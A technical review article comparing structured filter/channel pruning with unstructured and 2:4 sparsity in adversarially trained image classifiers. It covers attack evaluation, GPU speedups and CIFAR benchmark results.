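# Structured Channel Pruning versus Unstructured Sparsity in Adversarially Robust Models

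## Adversarial training, pruning and what gets removed

Pruning, which dates back to the late 1980s, removes weights from a neural network so that it takes up less storage or runs faster. Ordinary image classifiers tolerate it well because many of the weights that help during training are not needed afterwards. Classifiers that must also withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake, are harder to prune, and the result depends a good deal on what is removed. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels, the units that make up a convolutional network's layers, and leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware.

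Most measurements in this field use two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers report each network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack.

### Attacks and adversarial training

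Szegedy et al. (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible perturbation, chosen to maximize a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such images as inputs with small worst-case perturbations that produce a wrong answer with high confidence, and used them as training data.

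A "worst-case" change to an image is only defined once its size is limited. The usual limit is on the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation). With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attacker can independently raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values by up to about 3 percent of the full range. On ImageNet the limit is often 4/255.

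The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. For a training set of $n$ images, its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the perturbation, $\epsilon$ for the limit and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the images are the ones the attack has just produced. Later variants such as TRADES and MART change the loss and keep this two-level arrangement.

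Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at or near the original image, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven such steps per image, using $\alpha$ = 2/255 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255. The trained network classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 percent under a one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD and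 45.8 percent under twenty. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust training needs much more network capacity than ordinary training, which is the basic reason to expect pruning to cause problems.

Those three robust accuracy figures are for the same network under different attacks. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but an attack may miss one that exists if its search is poor. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it.

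Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness figures to two features of standard PGD, its fixed step size and its usual cross-entropy loss. The fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow even if an adversarial example lies nearby. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests, with 81.30 percent clean accuracy, scored 79.67 percent under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy but 40.22 percent under their full set of attacks.

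That full set is AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, and an image counts as correctly classified only if every one of them fails:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. This version aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
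- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all and so cannot suffer from vanishing ones.

Across 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. It has since become the reference evaluation, but pruning research has been slow to adopt it. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark, found that nine of 26 methods had been evaluated with AutoAttack, while the other 17 relied mainly on PGD. Results under PGD alone can still be useful for comparing two pruned networks that faced the same attack, but they probably overstate each network's robust accuracy, by an amount that varies between networks.

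### Pruning with a robust loss

Pruning usually involves training a dense model, choosing which weights to keep, and fine-tuning those weights. Robust pruning follows the same three stages but uses a robust loss in each. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still describes this as the typical procedure, with AutoAttack at 8/255 as the final test on CIFAR-10.

The middle stage is where pruning becomes a mathematical problem of its own. A mask $m$ holds a one for every weight that stays and a zero for every weight that goes. If the dense model has $p$ weights and the target sparsity is $s$, the mask may contain at most $k=p(1-s)$ ones, so a network of ten million weights at 90 percent sparsity keeps one million. The task is to solve

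$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0\le k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own mask entry. Apart from the mask, this is the same objective as in adversarial training. It is hard to optimize because the entries of $m$ can only be zero or one, so gradient descent cannot search over masks, and there are far too many masks to try them all.

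The oldest shortcut is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they matter least. Many newer methods instead learn an importance score for each weight. At each training step, such a method keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, generates adversarial examples against the resulting sparse network and computes the loss on them. During backpropagation, it treats the hard cut-off as the identity function, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. The gradient therefore reaches the scores of all weights, including removed ones, so a removed weight can return. The weights themselves stay frozen until the pruning mask is final.

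HARP, introduced in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023), follows a typical schedule. On CIFAR-10, it searches for the mask over 20 passes through the training data and fine-tunes for 100, both against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Because ImageNet requires much more compute, HARP reduces the two stages to 5 and 25 passes there and uses a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training at 4/255.

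Of the 26 methods in the 2024 survey, 15 prune after training, six search for a sparse network and then train it, and five prune during training. Some methods remove weights over several rounds instead of all at once, but Piras and colleagues report that experiments comparing the two showed negligible differences.

### What each pattern removes

The formula allows zeros anywhere. Structured pruning restricts where they can fall, and understanding the effect of this restriction requires knowing how a convolutional layer stores its weights.

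A layer receives a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers, called input channels. In the first layer, these are the red, green and blue values of a colour image; in later layers, they are the outputs of the previous layer. Each filter slides across the whole stack and produces one new grid, called a feature map. The layer's weights form a four-dimensional array $W_{o,i,h,w}$, where $o$ selects the filter (and so the output), $i$ the input channel, and $h$ and $w$ the row and column within a small window, often 3 by 3. *Exploring the Regularity of Sparse Structure in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mao, Han and colleagues, 2017) uses this array to define the units that pruning can remove. A kernel is the window of weights that connects one input channel to one filter. A filter is all the kernels that share an output, and a channel is all the kernels that share an input.

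Take a layer with four filters, four input channels and 3 by 3 windows. It has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 weights in 16 kernels. Removing half of them looks quite different from one pattern to the next:

| Pattern | Smallest removable unit | Rule for the mask | What goes when 72 of 144 weights go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (unstructured) | 1 weight | none | any 72 weights |
| 2:4 (a case of N:M) | 1 weight, within a quota | at most 2 ones in each group of 4 | 2 weights from each of 36 groups |
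| Kernel | 9 weights | same value for all $h,w$ | 8 of the 16 kernels |
| Channel | 36 weights | same value for all $o,h,w$ | 2 of the 4 input channels |
| Filter | 36 weights | same value for all $i,h,w$ | 2 of the 4 filters |

Filter pruning leaves a dense 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 array, and channel pruning leaves a dense 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 array. The other three patterns leave a 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 array with zeros scattered through it, which runs faster only if the hardware or software can skip the zeros.

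*Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) defines N:M sparsity as having at most N nonzero weights in every group of M consecutive weights. Which weights are consecutive depends on how the layer is laid out in memory. If input channels come first, a group of four consists of the weights at one window position across four input channels of one filter. If those weights are 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, then 2:4 pruning by magnitude removes −0.1 and 0.3. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) use this rule in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* at the chip maker NVIDIA, whose processors have circuits for the 2:4 pattern. The rule removes two weights from every group, even when all four are large, but it doesn't remove whole filters or input channels.

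*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2023 survey, makes finer distinctions. For example, it includes a 1×N pattern, which removes N kernels together if they apply to the same input channel in N different filters.

Filter pruning also shrinks the next layer, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the next layer has eight filters, each taking the first layer's four feature maps as input, so that it holds 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 weights. Deleting the third of the first layer's four filters removes that filter's 36 weights and the feature map it produces. Each of the eight filters in the next layer then has a kernel with no input. Removing those eight kernels eliminates another 72 weights and leaves an 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 array, so both layers lose a quarter of their weights. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that deleting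 $m$ of a layer's $n$ filters removes the fraction $m/n$ of the computation in that layer and in the one after it.

Pruning can also start in the second layer. If it removes the third input channel from all eight filters, nothing uses the third feature map any longer, so the filter that produced it can be removed too. *Induced Feature Selection by Structured Pruning* (2023) treats filter pruning and channel pruning as two forms of the same operation. For this reason, it often matters little which term a paper uses, as long as both the filter and the matching input channels are actually removed.

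Residual networks, which supply many of the results on robust pruning, complicate the removal of filters. Each block in such a network adds its input, through a shortcut, to the output of its last convolution, so the two stacks of feature maps must match one for one. This restricts which filters can be removed, but not which individual weights. In the two-layer blocks that Li and colleagues pruned, the first convolution could lose any filter. The second could lose a filter only together with the matching map on the shortcut, and they used the shortcut to choose which filters to remove.

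### The two questions

The loss of clean accuracy from pruning larger units is well documented. Mao and colleagues pruned several ImageNet networks to the same sparsity in units of different sizes, using the same method and training schedule for each. With 24.8 percent of its convolutional weights left, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a top-five accuracy of 80.41 percent after weight pruning and 79.20 percent after kernel pruning. ResNet-50, with 40 percent of its weights left, had 92.34 and 92.07 percent, a gap small enough to ignore for many purposes. Pruning whole filters reduced accuracy more, and AlexNet lost nearly a full percentage point in the first round.

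None of those networks was tested against adversarial attacks, and the early evidence on robustness was more limited and partly contradictory. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed studies in which pruning helped robustness and others in which it hurt. These studies used different attacks and different amounts of retraining. Two of them compared pruning patterns with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues (2018) could compress networks further by removing weights than by removing filters, and Ye and colleagues (2019) likewise found that irregular weight pruning did best and filter pruning worst.

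How much more robust accuracy does a network lose from removing whole filters than from removing the same number of individual weights? Can an intermediate pattern, especially N:M sparsity, avoid that extra loss and still run faster? Zhou and colleagues designed their N:M training to combine the accuracy of weight pruning with the speed of structured pruning. They measured its ordinary performance on image classification, detection, segmentation, optical flow and translation, so whether it preserves robust accuracy remains open.

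## How each sparsity pattern becomes speed, and what matched compression means

Pruning makes a network faster only if the processor then does less arithmetic or moves less data. The positions of the zeros determine how much of either it can avoid.

### Removing filters leaves a smaller matrix

Graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest at multiplying matrices, so it helps to write a convolution as a matrix product. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 filters and 3 by 3 windows has 256 × 256 × 3 × 3 = 589,824 weights. Writing each filter as one row gives a weight matrix with 256 rows and 2,304 columns, nine for each input channel. Each column of a second matrix holds the 2,304 input values under the window at one position. The product of the two matrices contains all 256 feature maps. If the maps are 16 by 16, there are 256 positions, and the layer needs about 151 million multiplications per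 image. Danhofer (2024), in *Inducing Semi-Structured Sparsity by Masking for Efficient Model Inference in Convolutional Networks*, uses this form to apply 2:4 sparsity to convolutions and points out that the rewriting leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

Deleting a filter removes a row of the weight matrix. Deleting an input channel removes nine columns, along with the nine matching rows of the input matrix. The remaining weight matrix is smaller and has no gaps, so the same dense routine that ran the original layer can run it.

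If pruning halves the filters in every layer, the example layer loses half its rows, and it also loses half its columns because the layer before it produces half as many feature maps. It keeps 25 percent of its weights (128 × 128 × 3 × 3 = 147,456) and needs 25 percent of the multiplications. The first and last layers each keep about half their weights, because the first still receives three colour channels and the last must still produce one score per class.

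Cutting the layer's arithmetic to a quarter could make it at most four times faster, and the real gain is often smaller. A GPU splits a large matrix product into tiles and spreads them over many processing units, and a narrow layer may not have enough tiles to keep every unit busy. *A Closer Look at Structured Pruning for Neural Network Compression* found that the narrower layers left by structured pruning harmed throughput on both CPUs and GPUs. It recommended networks with fewer layers when inference speed is the priority.

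### Scattered zeros need addresses

Unstructured pruning at 90 percent sparsity leaves 58,982 nonzero weights in the example layer, but the matrix still has 256 rows and 2,304 columns. A dense routine therefore still performs all 151 million multiplications, nine tenths of them by zero. Many pruning experiments run this way. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019) simulated the sparse networks in *Sparse Networks from Scratch* with masks because they knew of no GPU-accelerated library for sparse tensors.

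To skip the zeros, software has to store only the nonzero weights and record where each one belongs. A common format, compressed sparse row, stores each value with its column number and notes where each row begins. Its size relative to the dense matrix is roughly

$$d\left(1+\frac{b_{\text{index}}}{b_{\text{value}}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the share of weights kept, $b_{\text{index}}$ the number of bits in a column number and $b_{\text{value}}$ the number of bits in a weight. With 16 bits for each, a surviving weight takes up twice its former space. The 90 percent sparse layer therefore needs about 20 percent of the dense storage, not 10, and at 50 percent sparsity the format saves nothing at all.

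Storing weights in fewer bits makes the relative overhead larger. Mishra and colleagues calculate that column numbers can add up to 200 percent to the storage of 8-bit weights, which would bring the 90 percent sparse layer to 30 percent of its dense 8-bit size. For 16-bit weights, more compact encodings would reduce the total. The example matrix has 2,304 columns, so each column number fits in 12 bits, which would bring the total to 17.5 percent of the dense size. A bitmap with one bit for every position, zero or not, would bring it to 16.25 percent. With either encoding, the processor has to unpack the positions before it can use them.

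Scattered weights hurt speed more than storage. A dense routine reads weights in long consecutive runs, copies a block of inputs into fast on-chip memory and reuses that block for many filters. When the weights are scattered, the processor must read a column number before it can fetch the matching input, which adds delay. Memory also delivers data in fixed-size lines, so much of each line is wasted when the routine needs only one or two values from it.

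Uneven rows also slow a GPU, which runs its threads in groups of 32. If one thread handles a row with 300 nonzero weights while the others have about 200 each, the others finish early and wait. *VENOM* (Ben-Nun, Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) lists this imbalance and inefficient memory transfers among the main obstacles to fast sparse routines. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the arithmetic in a modern dense matrix product, multiply small blocks of fixed shape and cannot skip zeros at arbitrary positions within them.

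Unstructured pruning can require very high sparsity before it gives any speedup on a GPU. Mishra and colleagues describe its benefit as negligible, and sometimes negative, even at 95 percent sparsity. Danhofer notes that irregular patterns above 97 percent often give no acceleration, and attributes this to missing library support. *Accelerating block sparse matrix multiplication on IPUs with PopSparse*, from the chip maker Graphcore, puts the usual threshold in earlier GPU work at 99 percent or more. It reports that on Graphcore's own processor, sparse multiplication beats dense multiplication at around 90 percent. Graphcore was promoting a competing product, and its gains came with large matrices whose zeros lay in blocks, so the 90 percent figure may not hold when the pruned weights are scattered individually.

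CPUs offer another route to speed. *Fast Sparse ConvNets* (Elsen, 2020) argued for replacing dense convolutions with sparse ones to make inference more efficient. By 2023, support for sparse inference was emerging on both CPUs and GPUs, and *SparseProp* (2023) added routines for training sparse networks on commodity hardware.

### How a sparse tensor core skips half the products

The 2:4 pattern removes most of these difficulties by keeping two weights in every group of four consecutive weights. Every row of the compressed matrix therefore has the same length, and the hardware can calculate where any group starts without looking it up. Each surviving weight came from one of four positions, so its index needs only two bits.

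In the earlier example group of 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, pruning keeps the weights 0.5 and −0.7. The compressed matrix stores these two values, and a separate array stores their positions, 0 and 3, as the bit pairs 00 and 11. Suppose the four matching inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 4. The sparse tensor core uses the stored positions to select the inputs 2 and 4, then calculates 0.5 × 2 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.8. A dense tensor core would get the same result with four multiplications, two of them by zero.

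Four dense 16-bit weights take 64 bits. The compressed group stores two 16-bit values and two 2-bit indices, which take 36 bits, or 56.25 percent of the dense size. This reduces the example layer from 1,179,648 bytes to 663,552. With 8-bit weights, the compressed size is 62.5 percent of the dense size. The format still stores two values for a group with three or four zeros, so the extra zeros save neither space nor time.

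This table compares versions of the example layer, assuming 16-bit weights and, for unstructured pruning, a 16-bit index for each nonzero weight:

| Version of the layer | Nonzero weights | Multiplications by nonzero weights | Storage | What the GPU needs to run it faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 589,824 | 100% | 100% | n/a |
| Half the filters removed in every layer | 147,456 | 25% | 25% | an ordinary dense routine |
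| 2:4 | 294,912 | 50% | 56.25% | sparse tensor cores |
| Unstructured, 75% sparsity | 147,456 | 25% | about 50% | a specialized sparse routine |
| Unstructured, 90% sparsity | 58,982 | 10% | about 20% | a specialized sparse routine |

2:4 pruning shrinks only the weight matrix. The inputs and feature maps stay dense and full-size, so the layer moves almost as much of that data as before.

### Doubled peak throughput and measured gains

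NVIDIA's A100, from the first GPU generation with sparse tensor cores, has a peak throughput for 16-bit values of 312 trillion operations per second on dense matrices and 624 trillion on 2:4 matrices. For 8-bit integers, the figures are 624 and 1,248 trillion. The sparse figures include skipped multiplications as if the hardware had performed them, so they indicate how fast the same layer could finish under ideal conditions.

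When Mishra and colleagues timed 8-bit matrix products on an A100, large matrices came close to the twofold speedup and smaller ones gained less. Large products do more arithmetic for each value they load, so halving the arithmetic saves a larger share of the time. NVIDIA's libraries also require the inner dimension of a 16-bit sparse product to be a multiple of 16. The example layer qualifies, since 2,304 = 144 × 16. A first layer with three colour channels and 3 by 3 windows has an inner dimension of 27, which is not a multiple of 16, and Mishra and colleagues leave such layers dense.

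A whole network gains less than its matrix products do. If those products take up a share $p$ of the original running time and become $g$ times faster, the network as a whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/g}$$

times faster. To take round numbers, a network that spends 80 percent of its time on products that 2:4 sparsity can accelerate would run 1.67 times faster if their speed doubled, and 1.36 times faster if they gained a factor of 1.5. The rest of the time goes to normalization, activation functions, data movement and any layers that stay dense.

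Published claims don't always distinguish these quantities. Danhofer's paper states that 2:4 sparsity makes convolutional networks more than twice as fast at inference, which exceeds the twofold upper limit that Mishra and colleagues give for the same hardware. The paper reports ImageNet accuracy and the number of training passes needed, but no inference times. Its results show that 2:4 masks can preserve clean accuracy, but the speedup is an expectation based on the hardware's specifications.

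### Hardware and software support

NVIDIA's cuSPARSELt library and TensorRT inference toolkit have supported 2:4 matrices since 2021. Other ratios take more effort because sparse tensor cores natively support only 2:4, or 1:2 for 32-bit inputs. Ben-Nun and colleagues worked around this limit with a two-stage pattern called V:N:M. It divides the weight matrix into blocks of V rows and M columns, keeps four columns in each block, and then applies 2:4 pruning within those four. When M is 8, this removes 75 percent of the weights and halves the number of input rows the GPU must load for each block.

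The large speedups reported for this format are for matrix products, not for complete convolutional networks. Ben-Nun and colleagues measured individual products running up to 37 times faster than with NVIDIA's dense library. In a large language model at 2:32 sparsity, the time spent on matrix products fell by a factor of 11, less than the 16-fold reduction in multiplications.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NM-SpMM*, object that two-stage pruning produces a different pattern from the N:M sparsity studied in training research, so methods designed to preserve accuracy under N:M don't carry over to it. Their routines need no sparse tensor cores and use a pattern that keeps N out of every M short vectors of weights, instead of N out of M single weights. The routines ran 1.4 to 6.3 times faster than NVIDIA's dense routines at sparsities between 50 and 87.5 percent. Counting only the arithmetic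 removed, the maximum speedup would be 2 times at 50 percent sparsity and 8 times at 87.5 percent. Longer vectors make the routines more efficient, but they restrict the mask more and reduce the network's accuracy.

Ma and colleagues' code works with 32-bit numbers on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. On an A100, those units peak at 19.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic. A pruned layer that ran 6.3 times faster than an unpruned one on the ordinary units would still be slower than an unpruned layer on tensor cores. The routines are therefore most useful where tensor cores are missing or where a network needs full 32-bit precision.

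Ma and colleagues also explain why speed stops keeping pace with sparsity. Above roughly 70 percent sparsity, data movement replaces arithmetic as the limit on the routine's speed. Their formula counts the inputs, compressed weights and outputs that each tile moves. For a tile with 64 rows and 128 columns of output and an inner dimension of 64, going from a dense matrix to 87.5 percent sparsity cuts the arithmetic to an eighth, but cuts the data moved only to three quarters, from 28,672 values to 21,504. Filter pruning partly avoids this limit because it shrinks the inputs and outputs along with the weights.

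*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) surveys sparse routines and software for CPUs and GPUs and concludes that production systems still leave most of sparsity's potential unused. It attributes this partly to the industry's preference for accuracy over computational efficiency, and partly to the difficulty of predicting or guaranteeing gains. Filter pruning, which leaves a dense network, is still the safest way to speed up a deployed image classifier, and 2:4 sparsity is the best supported alternative on recent NVIDIA GPUs.

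### The speedups reported for Dynamic Network Rewiring

Few robust-pruning papers report speed. *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. Its method, Dynamic Network Rewiring (DNR), trains a sparse network in a single run. After each pass through the training data, DNR removes the weights or channels with the smallest magnitudes and restores others whose recent gradients suggest they would reduce the loss. DNR supports both unstructured and channel pruning, which makes the two easier to compare.

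The published speedups come from networks that Kundu and colleagues trained without adversarial examples, so the errors below are for clean images. The compression ratio is the number of weights in the dense model divided by the number of nonzero weights after pruning. VGG16 is a convolutional network without shortcuts, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images.

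| Network and dataset | Unstructured: compression | Speedup | Clean error | Channel: compression | Speedup | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 34.57× | 1.29× | 6.50% | 12.61× | 6.06× | 8.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.32× | 1.31× | 5.19% | 5.67× | 2.43× | 5.36% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 20× | 1.07× | 27.14% | 2.76× | 2.06× | 28.78% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.45× | 1.13× | 24.9% | 5.57× | 2.41× | 25.28% |
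| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 11.55× | 1.01× | 40.96% | 1.74× | 1.53× | 42.61% |

On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 with unstructured sparsity has little more than a third as many nonzero weights as the channel-pruned one, yet by these figures it runs 4.7 times slower. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing over 91 percent of the weights individually gives a speedup of 1 percent, while removing about 43 percent of them as whole channels gives a speedup of 53 percent.

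Kundu and colleagues probably did not time these networks. They name the GPU they used, an NVIDIA V100, which predates sparse tensor cores, but they give no batch size, software routine or timing procedure, and they call the result a "possible practical speed up". To link the number of remaining channels to inference time, they cite earlier work, including Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's, whose training method DNR builds on.

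Dettmers and Zettlemoyer estimated training speedup in two ways. For the first, they assumed dense convolutions and scaled each convolution's running time by the proportion of channels whose weights were all zero, since software can drop those channels without changing the output. For the second, they assumed an ideal sparse convolution, which did not yet exist for fine-grained patterns, and scaled each running time by the operations saved. For one version of VGG16 with 5 percent of its weights, the estimated speedup was 1.36 times by the first method and 3.51 times by the second.

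DNR's figure of 1.29 for unstructured VGG16 is close to the first of these estimates, so Kundu and colleagues probably used the same calculation. If so, their comparison favours channel pruning, because it gives unstructured pruning no credit for zeros that a specialized routine could skip and ignores the efficiency that dense routines lose on narrow layers. The direction of the result agrees with the hardware evidence, but the 6.06 is better read as an estimate than as a measured latency. DNR's conclusion also mentions a speedup of up to about 10 times, which is higher than any entry in the table and seems to come from the share of channels remaining.

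### Four ways to match compression

In DNR, Kundu and colleagues found that channel pruning loses robust accuracy sooner than unstructured pruning as compression rises. But the extra compression that unstructured pruning allows does little for a user who needs a faster network. There are four common ways to match two pruned networks for comparison, and they can favour different sparsity patterns.

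Matching the number of nonzero weights shows how well each pattern uses the weights it keeps, so it is the right basis for asking whether the freedom to place zeros anywhere helps robustness. It is only an approximate guide to storage, because an unstructured layer also has to store indices. At 25 percent of the weights, the example layer with half its filters takes up 25 percent of the dense storage, while the unstructured version takes about 50 percent. To fit into the same memory, the unstructured layer would need 87.5 percent sparsity, leaving it with half as many weights as the structured layer. For a fixed storage limit, compressed size in bytes is therefore the better quantity to match.

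**Equal filters.** A percentage of filters is easily mistaken for a percentage of weights. Halving the filters in every layer removes 75 percent of the weights, so comparing the result with unstructured pruning at 50 percent sparsity gives the unstructured network twice as many weights. There is no sensible way to match the two patterns by filters, because unstructured pruning tends to leave some weights in almost every filter. On Tiny-ImageNet, an unstructured DNR network compressed 20.63 times still had 98.52 percent of its channels. Counting filters is useful for comparing two filter-pruning methods, or when feature-map memory is the constraint, since fewer filters produce fewer maps.

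**Equal FLOPs.** FLOPs are the arithmetic operations needed to classify one image. They can differ widely between networks with the same number of weights because a convolution reuses its weights at every position. A 3 by 3 layer with 64 input channels and 64 filters has 36,864 weights and performs about 37.7 million multiplications on 32 by 32 feature maps. A layer with 512 of each has 2,359,296 weights, 64 times as many, but performs the same number of multiplications on 4 by 4 maps. A method that prunes mostly late layers can therefore report high compression while saving little computation. Danhofer gives an example from ResNet-50, where the final linear layer holds roughly 8 percent of the weights but accounts for 0.3 percent of the operations. Matching by FLOPs works for estimating the arithmetic a network needs regardless of the device, but it predicts speed only where the device can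 skip the zeros.

**Equal latency** means that both models take the same time to classify an image on a given device. This matters most when there is a deadline, as with a camera that has to process 30 frames per second. Latency depends on the processor, software, numerical precision and batch size, so a ranking on one device may not hold on another. If DNR's CIFAR-10 figures for VGG16 are roughly right, the unstructured model has fewer weights and a lower clean error than the channel-pruned one, but only the channel-pruned model runs at least twice as fast as the dense model.

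The natural comparison for 2:4 sparsity is a filter-pruned network with about half the dense model's operations. This requires removing 29 percent of the filters from every layer, since removing 50 percent would leave only a quarter of the operations. The example layer would keep 181 of its 256 filters and 181 of its 256 input channels, for 294,849 weights, compared with 294,912 under 2:4. The two versions then have almost the same number of weights and operations, and timing them on the target device can show which is faster.

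## Robust accuracy after weight and filter pruning on CIFAR

The widest comparison of weight and filter pruning under AutoAttack is the 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues. They gathered working code for ten methods that prune individual weights, four of which can also prune filters. They ran all 14 versions on two networks (ResNet18 and VGG16), two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) and three sparsity levels, producing 168 models. They then tested each model on the whole test set using AutoAttack at 8/255.

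Because filter pruning tolerates less sparsity, Piras and colleagues tested it at 50, 75 and 90 percent, and weight pruning at 90, 95 and 99 percent. Only 90 percent was tested for both. The team trained the models itself and could not always reproduce published results. Two weight-pruning methods, MAD and RST, scored about 5 and 15 percentage points below their published figures on CIFAR-10. Several programs had to be extended to run on SVHN, and 14 of the 168 results are missing, all on that dataset. Piras and colleagues therefore base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

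### Four methods at 90 percent sparsity

The four methods with both weight and filter pruning versions work differently. Robust-ADMM alternates between adversarial training and pulling the weights towards a fixed sparsity limit. HARP learns which weights or filters to keep and how much to prune from each layer. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the dense model's outputs, without using adversarial examples. TwinRep prunes during adversarial training and represents each weight as the product of two trainable numbers.

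Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. TwinRep has no dense column because it doesn't start from a finished dense model.

| Network | Method | Dense | Weights, 90% | Filters, 90% | Robust accuracy, filters minus weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Robust-ADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 70.53 / 37.30 | −6.38 |
| ResNet18 | HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 77.88 / 41.59 | −3.81 |
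| ResNet18 | PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 76.41 / 28.56 | −16.79 |
| ResNet18 | TwinRep | n/a | 76.37 / 42.93 | 78.41 / 44.30 | +1.37 |
| VGG16 | Robust-ADMM | 74.65 / 41.59 | 74.76 / 39.92 | 58.58 / 31.79 | −8.13 |
| VGG16 | HARP | 80.18 / 45.09 | 80.70 / 42.83 | 66.45 / 35.62 | −7.21 |
| VGG16 | PwoA | 80.18 / 45.09 | 67.50 / 30.49 | 57.71 / 18.39 | −12.10 |
| VGG16 | TwinRep | n/a | 75.36 / 41.84 | 76.26 / 42.14 | +0.30 |

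Filter pruning gives lower robust accuracy than weight pruning in six of the eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 16.8 points, and lower clean accuracy in the same six, by 5.5 to 16.2 points. For Robust-ADMM and HARP, the two losses are roughly proportional. HARP's filter-pruned VGG16, for example, has about 18 percent less clean accuracy and 17 percent less robust accuracy than its weight-pruned counterpart. In these networks, the loss of robustness is part of a general loss of accuracy. PwoA loses a larger share of its robust accuracy than of its clean accuracy (37 percent versus 8 percent on ResNet18), probably because its fine-tuning includes no adversarial examples.

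The choice of method matters about as much as the choice of pruning pattern. At 90 percent, FlyingBird produces the best weight-pruned networks in the benchmark, with robust accuracy of 46.49 percent on ResNet18 and 43.95 percent on VGG16. TwinRep produces the best filter-pruned networks, with 44.30 and 42.14 percent. The gap is about two points, much smaller than the gap in the Robust-ADMM or PwoA results. Even this comparison slightly favours weight pruning, because its best result comes from ten methods and the best filter-pruning result comes from four.

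Training choices can also change the results as much as the choice of pruning pattern does. In 2025, Piras and colleagues tested their S2AP method against unmodified versions of HARP and HYDRA, another method that learns importance scores for weights, using the TRADES loss throughout. HARP's weight-pruned ResNet18 reached 49.47 percent at 90 percent sparsity, four points above the benchmark's 45.40 under the same attack and limit. Differences in training probably explain most of the gap. The benchmark has no error ranges, but in the 2025 tests, standard deviations between runs on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 0.1 to 1.4 points.

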